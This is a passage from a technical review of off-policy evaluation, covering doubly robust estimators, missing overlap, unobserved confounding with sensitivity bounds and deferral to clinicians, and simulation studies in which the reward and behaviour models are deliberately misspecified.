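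Errors in the behaviour model compound in the same way. If it underestimates every propensity by a tenth, the weight for a single decision is only 11% too large, which is harmless. But the combined weight on the last residual is more than twice its correct value after seven decisions, and almost three times after ten.

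## What the theory says neither model can repair

### Actions that nobody took

If nobody ever took the new policy's action in some kind of case, the doubly robust estimate has no residuals to correct the reward model, so it equals the direct method's estimate for those cases. Because the true propensity $\mu$ is zero, $\delta=1-\mu/\hat\mu$ equals 1 whatever the behaviour model estimates, and the bias is the reward model's whole error $\Delta$.

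Suppose a ward guideline forbids cutting the diuretic dose when a patient's lungs are full of fluid. The reward model, fitted to other patients, predicts that 40% of these patients would recover after a cut, but the true figure is 10%, so the estimate for them is 30 points too high. The behaviour model may not reveal the problem, because a logistic regression never outputs exactly zero. It might put the chance of a cut at 2%, which looks like limited but usable overlap. Very rare actions cause the same problem in practice. If doctors take an action once in a thousand cases, overlap holds formally, but 500 records have a 61% chance of containing no example of it.

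Weighting fails in a different way. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, proved that its bias is minus the sum of the untried actions' average rewards, each multiplied by the probability that the new policy would take that action. In effect, weighting assigns these actions a reward of zero, so the direction of the error depends on what zero means on the reward scale. With positive rewards, such as recovery rates, weighting undervalues policies that try something new. With losses recorded as negative numbers, it overvalues them, because a reward of zero means no loss at all.

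In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If 60% of the bad policy's choices are untried actions that would each bring −1, weighting misses that −0.6 and estimates the bad policy's value at −0.1 too. Even with unlimited data, an analyst could pick either. They show that, in the worst case, the loss is at least the range of possible rewards times the largest share of untried actions under any policy in the class, so one poorly supported policy is enough to cause the failure. Capping large weights, a common way to reduce noise, does not remove this bias.

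The simplest remedy is to set the probability of untried actions to zero and scale up the probabilities of the others. The resulting policy can never choose the best action in a context where nobody tried it, even if the records contain many similar actions in similar contexts. The system must also compute the past policy's action probabilities for every new case. When the past decision-makers were people, nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so the analyst has to pick a cut-off for the estimated propensity. Gutman and colleagues used limits of 0.21 and 0.9.

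Sachdeva and colleagues prefer to limit how often, on average, a policy may take untried actions. This can be measured from the weights, which average 1 over the records if the policy takes only tried actions and 0.4 if 60% of its choices are untried. They found that this restriction needed little computation and was effective for learning good policies. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the limit is 5%, the remaining bias from weighting is at most 0.05. When the records come from doctors' decisions, the propensities used in the weights have to be estimated, so the check is only as reliable as the behaviour model.

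A *pessimistic* learner keeps untried actions as options but gives each one the lowest plausible reward. It tries something new only if even that reward beats the alternatives. If the lowest plausible reward is the lowest possible one, the learner almost never departs from past practice, so pessimism is useful only with a tighter lower bound on reward.

Assuming *smoothness*, meaning that similar patients have similar average rewards, can provide such a bound. Suppose doctors never cut the dose when systolic blood pressure is below 90, and 40% of patients with a pressure of 90 recover after a cut. If the recovery rate changes by at most one percentage point per unit of pressure, it lies between 30% and 50% at a pressure of 80. If 25% of patients at 80 recover when the dose stays the same, cutting is better even in the worst case. If 35% do, a pessimistic learner keeps the dose the same, which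 may lower the recovery rate by as much as 15 percentage points. The assumed limit can be refuted from the records, for example if recovery rates change faster than that above 90, but it can't be confirmed below 90, where patients may react quite differently.

### Decisions that depend on something unrecorded

Unlike missing overlap, unobserved confounding leaves no gap in the data that an analyst can look for. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) illustrates this with an example in which all patients have the same record but are of two types, which doctors can partly tell apart at the bedside. The outcome is a risk, so lower numbers are better. For 1,000 patients, the example works out as follows.

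| Hidden type | Patients | Risk if treated | Risk if untreated | Number the doctors treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | −2 | 0 | 400 |
| B | 500 | 0 | −1 | 100 |

An algorithm that has only the record must apply the same policy to all these patients. Treating everyone has a true average risk of −1, and treating nobody has a risk of −0.5. The doctors achieve −1.2 because they treat mostly the patients who benefit.

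Of the 500 treated patients, 400 are type A, so the average risk among the treated is −1.6. An analyst who assumes the record contains everything relevant would replace the doctors' decisions with a rule to treat everyone. The analyst would expect this to lower the risk from −1.2 to −1.6, but it would raise the risk to −1.

Both models can fit the recorded variables exactly and still produce this mistake. The behaviour model gives a 0.5 chance of treatment, which is the share of patients the doctors treated. The reward model predicts −1.6 for a treated patient, which is the recorded average. The residuals are −0.4 for 400 treated patients and +1.6 for the other 100, so they sum to zero and the doubly robust estimate is still −1.6. Cross-fitting, more flexible models and more patients would not change this estimate.

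Both models are right about what the records contain but wrong about each hidden type of patient. The product of their errors explains the gap if we calculate it within each type. For type A, the reward model is off by +0.4 and $\delta$ is −0.6. For type B, the figures are −1.6 and +0.6. The products average −0.6, which is the difference between −1.6 and −1.

Even a correct reward model would not make the doubly robust estimate correct. Suppose a randomised trial had shown that treating everyone gives −1, and the analyst used −1 as the prediction. The treated patients' residuals would then average −0.6, and the weighted correction would move the estimate from −1 to −1.6. The direct method with the same reward model would stay at −1. Adding a behaviour model can therefore make a good estimate worse when there is unobserved confounding.

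### Limiting the hidden influence

The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Tan proposed in 2006, replaces ignorability with a weaker assumption. The analyst does not need to know what the unrecorded factor is, only how strongly it could have affected the decisions. Let $\mu(x)$ be the *nominal* propensity, which depends on the record alone, and $\mu(x,u)$ the true propensity, which also depends on the unrecorded factor $u$. The model assumes that

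$$\frac1\Gamma\;\le\;\frac{\mu(x,u)/(1-\mu(x,u))}{\mu(x)/(1-\mu(x))}\;\le\;\Gamma .$$

The parameter $\Gamma$ is the largest factor by which unrecorded information could have raised or lowered the odds of an action. A value of 1 means ignorability holds. In the example, the nominal propensity of 0.5 gives odds of 1, but the true odds are 4 for type A and 1/4 for type B, so $\Gamma=4$. If the nominal propensity is 20% and $\Gamma$ is 2, an individual patient's true propensity lies between 11% and 33%. The correct weight is then between 3 and 9, while the nominal weight is 5.

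Gao and Yin calculate the worst risk that weights within these ranges could produce. They prove that the worst case puts each weight at the top of its range for the records with the worst outcomes and at the bottom for the rest. A computer can therefore find it by sorting the outcomes and trying cut-off points. In the example, the 400 treated patients with a risk of −2 get a weight of 1.25 and the other 100 get a weight of 5. Each group then counts as 500 patients, and the average is −1. This equals the true risk because the doctors' use of the hidden type is as unfavourable to the algorithm as $\Gamma=4$ permits, but in general the worst case is worse than the true risk.

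Since −1 is worse than the doctors' −1.2, the method leaves these patients to the doctors. It jointly learns a *router*, which sends each case to a person or to the algorithm, and a policy for the algorithm's cases. Training alternates between finding the worst-case weights and adjusting both to reduce the risk under those weights. The doctors' results need no worst-case calculation because they are in the records, although this assumes the doctors will keep deciding as before. Gao and Yin prove that if the worst-case calculation shows an improvement over a baseline, the improvement is real, apart from sampling error. The guarantee requires the true propensities to lie within the limits set by $\Gamma$.

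Their experiments rely partly on simulation, since real data lack the hidden factor. In a fully synthetic test, the true $\Gamma$ was about 12 and the researchers tried assumed values from about 1 to 55. A cautious algorithm alone almost never beat the simulated people at any assumed value, but people and the algorithm together did so over a range of values near the true one.

Two further tests used 10,459 homeowners' credit applications and 7,288 patients from a stroke trial. Gao and Yin simulated three decision-makers, two with a $\Gamma$ of 1.1 and one with 2.7, and applied a penalty of 0.1 to each human decision. Approving a loan had an average risk of −2 for a good applicant and +2 for a bad one, compared with 0 for refusing. Methods that ignored confounding improved on a never-treat baseline in the loan data, but not consistently in other settings such as the stroke data. The new method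 did best with the correct values of $\Gamma$. When $\Gamma$ was set to 2.7 for all three decision-makers, it did less well but still reliably improved on the baseline.

The simulated decisions in these tests followed the formula that the method assumes, so the tests mainly show that the method works when its assumption holds. A test with five real people who labelled sentences as scientific or not is more informative. Gao and Yin created confounding in that test by deleting the highest 20% of outcomes in one group and the lowest 20% in the other. This confounding need not match the worst case that the method guards against. Their method still did best for a wide range of $\Gamma$, although the outcomes were simulated.

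### Tighter bounds and other ways to defer

Gao and Yin's worst-case weights follow earlier work by Kallus and Zhou, who trained an algorithm to decide every case itself. Their learner minimises its worst-case regret against a baseline, such as treating nobody, so it keeps to the baseline when the evidence is too weak. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, argue that this method's bounds can be looser than necessary. They also object that it needs propensity estimates as accurate as those from a correct simple parametric model, which rules out methods such as random forests, and that its optimisation requires policies with smooth formulas, which rules out decision trees.

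The bound is loose because each weight varies within its own range, with no constraint on the total. In the example, the weights of the 500 treated patients should add up to 1,000, since they represent all 1,000 patients. With an assumed $\Gamma$ of 2, the worst-case weights are 1.5 and 3 and add up to only 900. Requiring the weights to add up to 1,000 gives a less pessimistic bound on the risk of treating everyone.

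| Assumed $\Gamma$ | Worst risk, weights free within their ranges | Worst risk, weights with the right total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.60 | −1.60 |
| 2 | −1.33 | −1.40 |
| 3 | −1.14 | −1.20 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The looser calculation favours the doctors, with their −1.2, once $\Gamma$ exceeds about 2.7. The tighter one does so only above 3.

Jin and colleagues apply the tighter bound, which Dorn and Guo derived in 2023, separately to treated and untreated patients. They keep the recorded outcomes of the treated patients. For the untreated ones, they use the outcomes of similar treated patients, weighting the worst $1/(1+\Gamma)$ of those outcomes by $\Gamma$ and the rest by $1/\Gamma$. At $\Gamma=4$, the worst fifth get a weight of 4 and the rest a weight of $1/4$.

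They then construct doubly robust scores for this worst-case value, so that small errors in the estimated propensities and outcome distributions have no first-order effect. The models' errors need only shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ for regret to fall at the same $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate as in Athey and Wager's theorem. But this regret compares worst-case values, not real ones. The theorem also requires every estimated model to converge to the truth, so none of them can stay wrong. The doubly robust scores help to estimate the bound, but the protection against confounding comes entirely from $\Gamma$.

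Jin and colleagues offer two goals. *Max-min welfare* picks the policy with the best worst-case value, so it treats if the worst case of treatment beats the worst case of no treatment. *Max-min improvement* picks the policy with the largest worst-case gain over treating nobody, so it treats only if the worst case of treatment beats the best case of no treatment. In simulations with 2,000 cases and a true $\Gamma$ of about 4.5, a method that ignored confounding treated 95% of people. Max-min improvement achieved higher average welfare when the assumed $\Gamma$ was below the true value, and max-min welfare did so when it was above. Under Kallus and Zhou's method, the share of people treated fell abruptly as the assumed $\Gamma$ rose.

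The two goals led to very different policies on data from an American job-training study of about 9,200 applicants. The study offered training at random, but about 23% of applicants did not follow their assignment, perhaps because of motivation, health or childcare. The researchers therefore treated actual participation as confounded. They also subtracted the average training cost of $1,216 from participants' earnings. The policy that ignored confounding assigned training to nearly everyone. The max-min improvement policy assigned it to almost nobody once $\Gamma$ reached 1.5. The max-min welfare policy still assigned it to about 75% of applicants at $\Gamma=2$, choosing those with at least 10.5 years of education and previous earnings below $35,144, but to only about 5% when $\Gamma$ was 2.5 or higher.

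Jin and colleagues also studied 3,826 children and their places in Head Start, an American preschool programme for poor families. The policy that ignored confounding gave places to 1.23% of children and favoured higher incomes. As $\Gamma$ rose from 1 to 4, the main criterion changed from family income to birth weight and then to the mother's test score. Jin and colleagues argue that the cautious policies fit the programme's mission better. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that the children would learn more, and an administrator can't rely much on a policy whose main criterion keeps changing with $\Gamma$.

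Others object that worst-case methods are too cautious to be useful. In *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the bounds to decide when to ask a person. They calculate an interval for the average outcome of each of two actions. The probability of deferring is the length of the overlap between the intervals, divided by the total length they cover. The probabilities of the two actions depend on the distance between the intervals' midpoints, divided by the same total length. A model learns to reproduce these three probabilities, and the system takes the option with the highest one. In their example, higher outcomes are better, and the interval is 5 to 15 without treatment and 8 to 18 with it. The overlap is 7 out of 13, which gives a deferral probability of 0.54 and action probabilities of 0.39 for no treatment and 0.61 for treatment.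 If the model reproduced these numbers, the system would treat the patient without asking anyone, although the intervals overlap over more than half of their combined range.

Li and colleagues repeated Gao and Yin's synthetic experiment ten times. Their method had lower regret than nearly every other learned policy and stayed stable for all assumed values of $\Gamma$, whereas Gao and Yin's did much worse when the assumed value was far from the true one. On partly simulated data about infants, Li and colleagues' method deferred less than a third as often as an earlier method by Ghoummaid and Shalit, with better results.

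However, their three numbers include no information about how well the person decides. In the two-type example with $\Gamma=4$, the tight bounds put the risk between −1.75 and −1 with treatment and between −0.875 and −0.5 without it. The intervals do not overlap, so the deferral probability is zero and the system treats everyone. Its risk is −1, but the doctors would have achieved a lower, and therefore better, risk of −1.2. The separation shows only that treatment is better on average for patients with this record. Some of those patients may still be better off without it, and a doctor may know which ones.

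Ghoummaid and Shalit's method takes the person's results into account by including the recorded outcome in the cost of deferring. Li and colleagues criticise this as noisy. In their example, patients with the same record have deferral costs of −12 and −4 because their outcomes were 17 and 9. But the noise averages out over many similar patients, and discarding the outcomes to gain stability also discards the evidence of the expert's skill.

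### Choosing $\Gamma$ and paying for caution

No amount of data determines $\Gamma$. The records in the two-type example would look the same if the doctors had chosen at random and treatment really had an average risk of −1.6, in which case $\Gamma$ would be 1. Jin and colleagues admit that setting $\Gamma$ from expert knowledge is ad hoc, and they leave the problem open.

Gao and Yin suggest using the recorded variables as a reference for choosing $\Gamma$. The analyst leaves one out, refits the behaviour model and measures how much the odds of each action change. In the invented hospital, doctors cut the dose for 80% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones, or 50% overall. Knowing the severity changes the odds from 1 to 4 or to 1/4, so the reference value is 4. If the doctors agree that nothing missing from the chart influenced them as much as severity did, $\Gamma=4$ is a generous allowance.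 This judgement rests on the doctors' own account, and several small omissions may together matter more than severity. Gao and Yin note that the analyst can also leave out a group of related variables, which may imitate a hidden factor better.

The exact value of $\Gamma$ is often unnecessary. With the tighter bounds, the choice between the doctors and the algorithm depends only on whether $\Gamma$ is above or below 3. Clinicians can more easily discuss whether bedside impressions could have tripled the odds of treatment than how biased the estimate is. Jin and colleagues similarly recommend repeating the analysis for a range of values.

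The objection that caution reduces reward is correct, and the loss can be large. If an analyst assumes $\Gamma=10$ in the two-type example, the worst-case risk of treating everyone is −0.88 and the best-case risk of treating nobody is −0.89. Max-min improvement then treats nobody, for a true risk of −0.5 instead of −1. The loss is smaller when a competent person can take over. Under the same assumption, Gao and Yin's method hands the patients to the doctors and achieves a risk of −1.2. The main effect of an excessive $\Gamma$ is then that people are paid to make decisions the algorithm could have made. The case for a large $\Gamma$ is therefore much stronger in a system that can defer to people than in one that must decide every case alone.

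### Both models wrong, with complete records

When overlap and ignorability hold but neither model is accurate, the bias of the doubly robust estimator is the product of the two models' errors. Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023), in *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation*, prove for several standard problems that no other formula using the same two models can do better unless the analyst makes further assumptions.

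They call a method *structure-agnostic* if it treats the two models as black boxes and relies only on how accurate they are. They prove a *minimax lower bound*, which means that in the worst case over every situation compatible with that accuracy, no method improves on the standard correction by more than a constant factor. Their causal example is the *expected conditional covariance*, which measures how closely an action and a good outcome go together among patients with the same record. The standard estimate multiplies each patient's two residuals, one from each model, and averages the products.

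A small example shows why the limit exists. The behaviour model gives every patient a 50% chance of a dose cut, and the other model gives every patient a 50% chance of recovery. In the records, 30% of patients had a cut and recovered, 20% had a cut and did not recover, 20% recovered without a cut, and 30% had neither. The standard estimate of the covariance between dose cuts and recovery is 0.05.

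Now suppose the charts divide the patients into thousands of types, so that hardly any two recorded patients share one. Both models are off by 0.1 for every type. In one world, half the types have a 60% chance of a cut and a 60% chance of recovery, the other half have a 40% chance of each, and the true covariance is 0.04. In another world, half the types have a 60% chance of a cut and a 40% chance of recovery, the other half have the reverse, and the true covariance is 0.06. Both worlds produce the same four percentages. With only one patient per type, the analyst cannot tell the worlds apart, so any estimate is wrong in one of them by at least 0.01, which is the product of the two models' errors (0.1 × 0.1).

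This resembles unobserved confounding, except that the charts contain the relevant information and the problem shrinks as records accumulate. Once many types have two or more patients, the analyst can see whether the types with a high chance of a cut also have a high chance of recovery.

*GDR-learners* (2025), a paper on generative models of treatment outcomes, cites a 2025 paper by Jikai Jin and Vasilis Syrgkanis on the optimality of doubly robust learning in the same structure-agnostic sense. Jin and Syrgkanis study the treatment effect itself, which is closer to what a policy learner needs than the covariance is. These bounds apply to estimates made with two given models. An analyst may still be able to fit better models, and the errors may happen to cancel on a particular data set.

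*Higher-order* methods can do better under additional assumptions. They correct the estimate further, for example by comparing pairs of similar patients. In the construction above, two patients of the same type would provide the missing information. Exact matches are rare, so the method has to compare patients with nearly the same record. The analyst must then know how quickly the true propensities and rewards change from one record to the next.

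With enough smoothness, the gain is considerable. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite work by Bickel and Ritov on a simpler problem, estimating the integral of a squared density. An error of order $1/\sqrt n$ is possible there if the density has more than $d/4$ derivatives, where $d$ is the number of variables, whereas the usual argument for doubly robust estimates needs about $d/2$. For the 200 items in the diuretics records, this lowers the requirement from about 100 derivatives to about 50, which is still a strong assumption. The method also loses its guarantee if the true functions are rougher than assumed. Even for the expected conditional covariance, Balakrishnan and colleagues note that the best possible accuracy under smoothness is not fully known, except when the distribution of patient records is known or easy to estimate.

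*Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness* (2024) combines the two approaches. Its analysis averages over pairs of cases with similar predictions from the fitted models, so it requires smoothness in those few predictions. This is more plausible than smoothness in 200 chart items, and it is close to the assumption behind van der Laan and colleagues' calibration method.

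## Simulations in which the models are made wrong on purpose

The bias formula shows that a second wrong model can shrink or enlarge the error, but not which happens with the models analysts usually fit. Records of real decisions can't settle this, because nobody knows the true value of an untried policy. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true rewards and propensities and generates records from them, so the policy's true value is known. The researcher can then make the reward model, the behaviour model or both wrong, and measure the resulting error. Repeating this on many fresh samples separates the bias, which is the average error, from the *root mean squared error*, which is the typical size of an error and includes the noise.

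### Right information in the wrong form

Much of the argument about two wrong models goes back to a simulation by Kang and Schafer. In it, half of a population has a recorded outcome, and the analyst wants the average outcome for everyone. The same calculation gives the value of "treat everyone" when doctors treated half the patients. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, a response printed with their article, welcomed the simple problem because it shows the basic issues without heavier notation.

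Four independent standard normal variables, $z_1$ to $z_4$, determine both the outcome and the propensity $\mu$:

$$y=210+27.4z_1+13.7(z_2+z_3+z_4)+\varepsilon,$$

$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}=-z_1+0.5z_2-0.25z_3-0.1z_4.$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ has a variance of 1. The true average is 210, but the recorded outcomes average 200 and the unrecorded ones 220. An analyst who had the four variables could fit both formulas correctly with ordinary linear and logistic regression. Kang and Schafer instead supplied disguised versions:

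$$x_1=e^{z_1/2},\qquad x_2=\frac{z_2}{1+e^{z_1}}+10,$$

$$x_3=\Big(\frac{z_1z_3}{25}+0.6\Big)^3,\qquad x_4=(z_2+z_4+20)^2.$$

The disguise loses essentially no information, since one can solve these equations for the original variables. There is therefore no unobserved confounding, but the analyst's models are misspecified. Kang and Schafer remark that nobody would find the right formulas from the disguised variables "except by divine revelation".

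The wrong models also appear to fit well. In one sample of 200, the linear reward model explained 81% of the variance in the recorded outcomes, and its residuals showed no obvious pattern. A standard check on the form of the behaviour model also gave no significant result. For both models, the correlation between the right and wrong versions was about 0.9. Kang and Schafer based the design on a study of dieting and body mass index among high-school students, in which a linear regression also explained 81% of the variance.

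The simulations used 1,000 samples of 200 cases and 1,000 samples of 1,000 cases. The weighting estimator in this table divides by the sum of the weights, which makes its estimates less variable.

| Method | Models | Bias, 200 cases | Typical error, 200 cases | Bias, 1,000 cases | Typical error, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | Reward right | −0.08 | 2.48 | 0.00 | 1.17 |
| Direct method | Reward wrong | −0.57 | 3.26 | −0.84 | 1.72 |
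| Weighting | Behaviour right | −0.27 | 3.86 | −0.01 | 1.81 |
| Weighting | Behaviour wrong | 1.58 | 8.35 | 5.05 | 12.10 |
| Doubly robust | Both right | −0.08 | 2.48 | 0.00 | 1.17 |
| Doubly robust | Only reward wrong | 0.25 | 3.28 | 0.06 | 1.75 |
| Doubly robust | Only behaviour wrong | −0.08 | 2.48 | −0.02 | 1.49 |
| Doubly robust | Both wrong | −5.12 | 12.96 | −21.03 | 157.21 |

When one model was right, the doubly robust estimate had almost no bias, as the theorem implies. When both were wrong and the sample had 1,000 cases, its typical error was about 90 times that of the direct method using the same wrong reward model. More data made it worse, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a case with an enormous weight. Such cases only partly explain the result, because the doubly robust estimate also had the largest median error, which doesn't depend on how bad the worst samples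 are. The median error was 5.32 for the doubly robust estimate, 2.80 for weighting and 1.15 for the direct method.

The first disguised variable explains much of the failure. When $z_1$ goes from 0 to 1, $x_1$ rises by 0.65, but when $z_1$ goes from 2 to 3, $x_1$ rises by 1.76. A behaviour model that treats each unit of $x_1$ alike therefore makes the estimated propensity fall much too fast at high values. Underestimating the propensity is dangerous because the correction helps only while the estimate is more than half the true propensity. The reward model's predictions are also slightly too high at the extremes, so the residuals there tend to be negative. The small estimated propensities give these residuals huge weights, which pull the estimate far below 210.

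Kang and Schafer tried several other ways of combining the two models. With 1,000 cases and both models wrong, fitting the regression with inverse propensities as weights gave a typical error of 3.33. Sorting cases into five groups by estimated propensity and adding the group to the reward model as a predictor gave 2.10, the best doubly robust result. Adding the inverse propensity as a predictor gave about 230,000. Double robustness is a property of very large samples, and it was little help to this last version. Even with the right variables in the reward model, its typical error was 1,593 when the behaviour model was wrong, although its median error was only 0.83.

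None of these variants beat the direct method's 1.72. Kang and Schafer concluded that, "in at least some settings, two wrong models are not better than one". But with 1,000 cases, the direct method's bias was 56% of its standard deviation. Confidence intervals begin to fail at about 40%, so an analyst would have trusted the direct method's point estimate too much, even though it was the best available.

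### The reply, and estimators that stay within bounds

In *Comment*, also printed with the article, Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) reran the simulation and got the same pattern, but disputed Kang and Schafer's conclusion. They argued that the weights in this example vary greatly, a situation in which Robins and Wang had already warned in 2000 that a purely predictive method may be preferable. They also argued that the example happens to suit the direct method unusually well.

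One reason is that the hidden variables predict the outcome almost perfectly, with noise making up less than a thousandth of its variance. When the reward model is right, its residuals are close to zero, so multiplying them by even absurd weights barely changes the estimate. The test in which only the behaviour model is wrong was therefore easy. The other reason is that the wrong linear model happened to extrapolate well to some cases without a recorded outcome that lie far from all the cases with one.

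To test this, Robins and colleagues kept the population and the formulas but reversed which outcomes the analyst could see. The direct method then had more bias and larger error than every doubly robust estimator they considered. This is a strong reply because the methods ranked in the opposite order even though the covariates were disguised in the same way.

Robins and colleagues also pointed out that the direct method is doubly robust in a narrow sense. Least squares leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every variable in the regression. If the inverse propensities are a linear function of those variables, the weighted residuals sum to exactly zero and the doubly robust correction disappears. The direct estimate is therefore right in large samples when the true inverse propensity is linear, even if the reward model is wrong. They admitted that hardly anyone would choose such a behaviour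 model, since it can produce propensities outside the range from 0 to 1. They argued that Kang and Schafer had shown the weakness of logistic behaviour models rather than of double robustness.

Robins and colleagues proposed using estimators that can't leave the range of possible answers. In one of their samples of 1,000, a case with a recorded outcome had an estimated propensity below 1/17,000. If the outcome had been yes or no, and this case a yes, it alone would have pushed the plain weighting estimate of a proportion above 17. They accept some bias to prevent this. One kind of bounded estimator adjusts the propensities until the doubly robust estimate is a weighted average of recorded outcomes. Another adjusts the regression until the weighted residuals sum to zero, so that the estimate is an average of predictions. With a yes-or-no outcome, a logistic regression keeps those predictions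 between 0 and 1.

The next table gives typical errors on Kang and Schafer's original design, calculated from the mean squared errors that Robins and colleagues report.

| Estimator | Both wrong, 200 cases | Both wrong, 1,000 cases | Only reward wrong, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 3.33 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Standard doubly robust | 13.03 | 83.95 | 1.68 |
| The same, with the correction divided by the sum of weights | 7.39 | 13.90 | 1.67 |
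| Weighted average of recorded outcomes | 4.10 | 3.81 | 1.45 |
| Weighted regression | 3.84 | 3.33 | 1.39 |
| Weighted regression with the propensity as an extra predictor | 3.86 | 2.83 | 1.26 |

Kang and Schafer measured an error of 157 where Robins and colleagues got 84, although both used 1,000 samples of the same design. A handful of samples determines such figures, and the reply warns that 1,000 repetitions are too few to measure the error of very skewed estimators. The bounded estimators are far steadier. They lose little accuracy when both models are wrong in a small sample, and they are clearly more accurate than the direct method when the behaviour model is right. But on the original data with both models wrong, the direct method is still more accurate.

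The size of the smallest estimated propensities seems to matter more than whether the two models are wrong. Kang and Schafer compared their results with four earlier examples by Bang and Robins. The behaviour models in those examples used only yes-or-no variables, which helps keep propensities away from zero. In one example, the estimated propensities lay between 0.25 and 0.5, and the wrong reward model explained only 0.1% of the variance, which put the direct method at about the greatest possible disadvantage. Even so, with both models wrong, the doubly robust method beat both competitors in only one of the four examples, and by a small margin. In an earlier analysis of a clinical trial with dropouts, where the smallest fitted propensities were 0.14 and 0.07, Schafer and Kang had found a doubly robust method slightly better than a predictive one.

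### Nine data sets with known propensities

Dudík and colleagues knew the propensities in their experiment on nine classification data sets, so only the reward model was wrong. To evaluate a policy, they trained a classifier on half of each data set with all labels visible, and treated its error rate on the other half as the true value. They then estimated that error rate 500 times, each time from one randomly drawn label per example. In a separate test, they trained new classifiers on partly hidden labels, using 30 random splits of each data set. The last two columns give these classifiers' error rates.

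| Data set | Direct method, typical error | Weighting, typical error | Doubly robust, typical error | Classifier trained with weighting | Classifier trained with doubly robust losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ecoli | 0.129 | 0.137 | 0.101 | 52.9% | 28.9% |
| glass | 0.147 | 0.194 | 0.142 | 67.4% | 50.2% |
| letter | 0.213 | 0.049 | 0.030 | 93.0% | 60.7% |
| optdigits | 0.175 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 64.4% | 9.0% |
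| page-blocks | 0.063 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| pendigits | 0.208 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 53.6% | 12.7% |
| satimage | 0.174 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 40.2% | 17.1% |
| vehicle | 0.281 | 0.062 | 0.058 | 39.5% | 31.6% |
| yeast | 0.193 | 0.099 | 0.076 | 73.0% | 52.9% |

The direct method's bias ranged from 0.063 to 0.281, while the bias of weighting and of the doubly robust method never exceeded 0.007. The doubly robust method estimated value with less error than weighting on seven data sets, though the gain was often small. Its error was equal on one data set and marginally higher on pendigits. On the two smallest data sets, ecoli and glass, even the direct method was more accurate than weighting, despite its bias.

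The gain in learning was much larger. In optdigits, a set of handwritten digits, a randomly drawn label is wrong nine times out of ten. Weighting then assigns a loss of 10 to that label and zero to the nine others, so these losses do not distinguish the correct digit from the other eight. The doubly robust method fills in a predicted loss for each of the nine. A second learning algorithm, based on decision trees, also did better with doubly robust losses on all nine data sets. On six of them it beat the Offset Tree, a method designed for learning from partly revealed labels.

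Dudík and colleagues left the direct method out of the learning test because its value estimates had been so poor. This leaves a gap in the evidence, since a biased reward model may still rank the labels well.

Because the propensities were known, the behaviour model was exact, so the experiment also did not test the harder half of double robustness, the case where that model is wrong. Overlap was ideal too, since every label had at least a 1 in 26 chance of being chosen. No weight could therefore exceed 26, whereas Robins and colleagues reported a weight above 17,000. The same applies to a second test, because Dudík and colleagues chose the sampling probabilities themselves. They estimated the average number of visits to a web portal from a biased sample of about 3.9 million browser records, and the doubly robust error was on average 13.6% lower than that of weighting.

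### Estimating the behaviour model as well

*Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (Lee and Paik, 2024) introduces DRUnknown, an estimator for decisions made by people, whose propensities are unknown. It builds on work by Cao, Tsiatis and Davidian (2009). DRUnknown first fits the behaviour model by maximum likelihood, the usual method. It then chooses the reward model's coefficients to minimise the variance of the final value estimate, instead of to predict rewards best. An auxiliary term accounts for the propensities being estimates. Lee and Paik prove that, if the behaviour model has the right form, no other doubly robust estimator using the same propensity estimates has a smaller variance in large samples.

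The main simulation of DRUnknown had ten actions and rewards that grew exponentially with a combination of five variables. The reward model was linear and therefore wrong, while the behaviour model had the correct logistic form. Each method's mean squared error over 100 data sets was divided by that of weighting with the true propensities. With 10,000 records, the relative error was 0.76 for weighting with estimated propensities, 0.74 for an earlier variance-minimising doubly robust method, and 0.68 for DRUnknown. With 5,000 records, the figures were 0.89, 0.81 and 0.80.

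Estimated propensities work better than the true ones because estimation removes some of the chance imbalance in the sample, provided that the behaviour model has the right form. Suppose doctors cut the dose for severe patients with a probability of 20%, but in one sample they happened to do so for 24 out of 100. The true propensity gives each of the 24 a weight of 5, so together they count as 120 patients. With the estimated propensity of 24%, they count as 100, which is the correct number.

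Lee and Paik also kept that condition in their test on six classification data sets. The past policy was a mixture of a known classifier and random choice, and they had to estimate only the mixing proportion. DRUnknown had the lowest error on all six data sets, with relative scores from 0.55 to 0.96. The reward model was a constant, so the results show how to make the best of a poor reward model. The test did not cover a wrong behaviour model, which is the more worrying case when the decision-makers are doctors.

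### Spoiling each model in turn when learning a policy

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) tested policy learning with each model wrong on its own and with both wrong. The setting is an invented home-visiting programme with two decisions per family. A policy sets a threshold for each decision, and a family gets a visit if its current score is below that threshold. Low-scoring families benefit most, but past practice favoured high-scoring ones and achieved only 58% of the best possible value.

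Rawat compared the direct method, weighting and a doubly robust method that works backwards from the second decision, as Athey and Wager's approach does when extended to several decisions. In each of 40 repetitions, all three used the same simulated families and two-part cross-fitting. With 4,000 families and correct models, the direct method's policy fell short of the best value by 0.04%, the doubly robust policy by 0.34% and the weighting policy by 0.89%. The direct method had a considerable advantage here because Rawat built the correct reward model from the formulas and constants that generated the data.

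The doubly robust method did not learn at a faster rate than the other two. Regret multiplied by $\sqrt n$ stayed bounded for all three methods as the number of families grew from 250 to 4,000, and the direct method improved fastest. This is consistent with the theory, because multiplying two errors helps most when flexible models converge slowly, and the correct models here had only a few coefficients to estimate.

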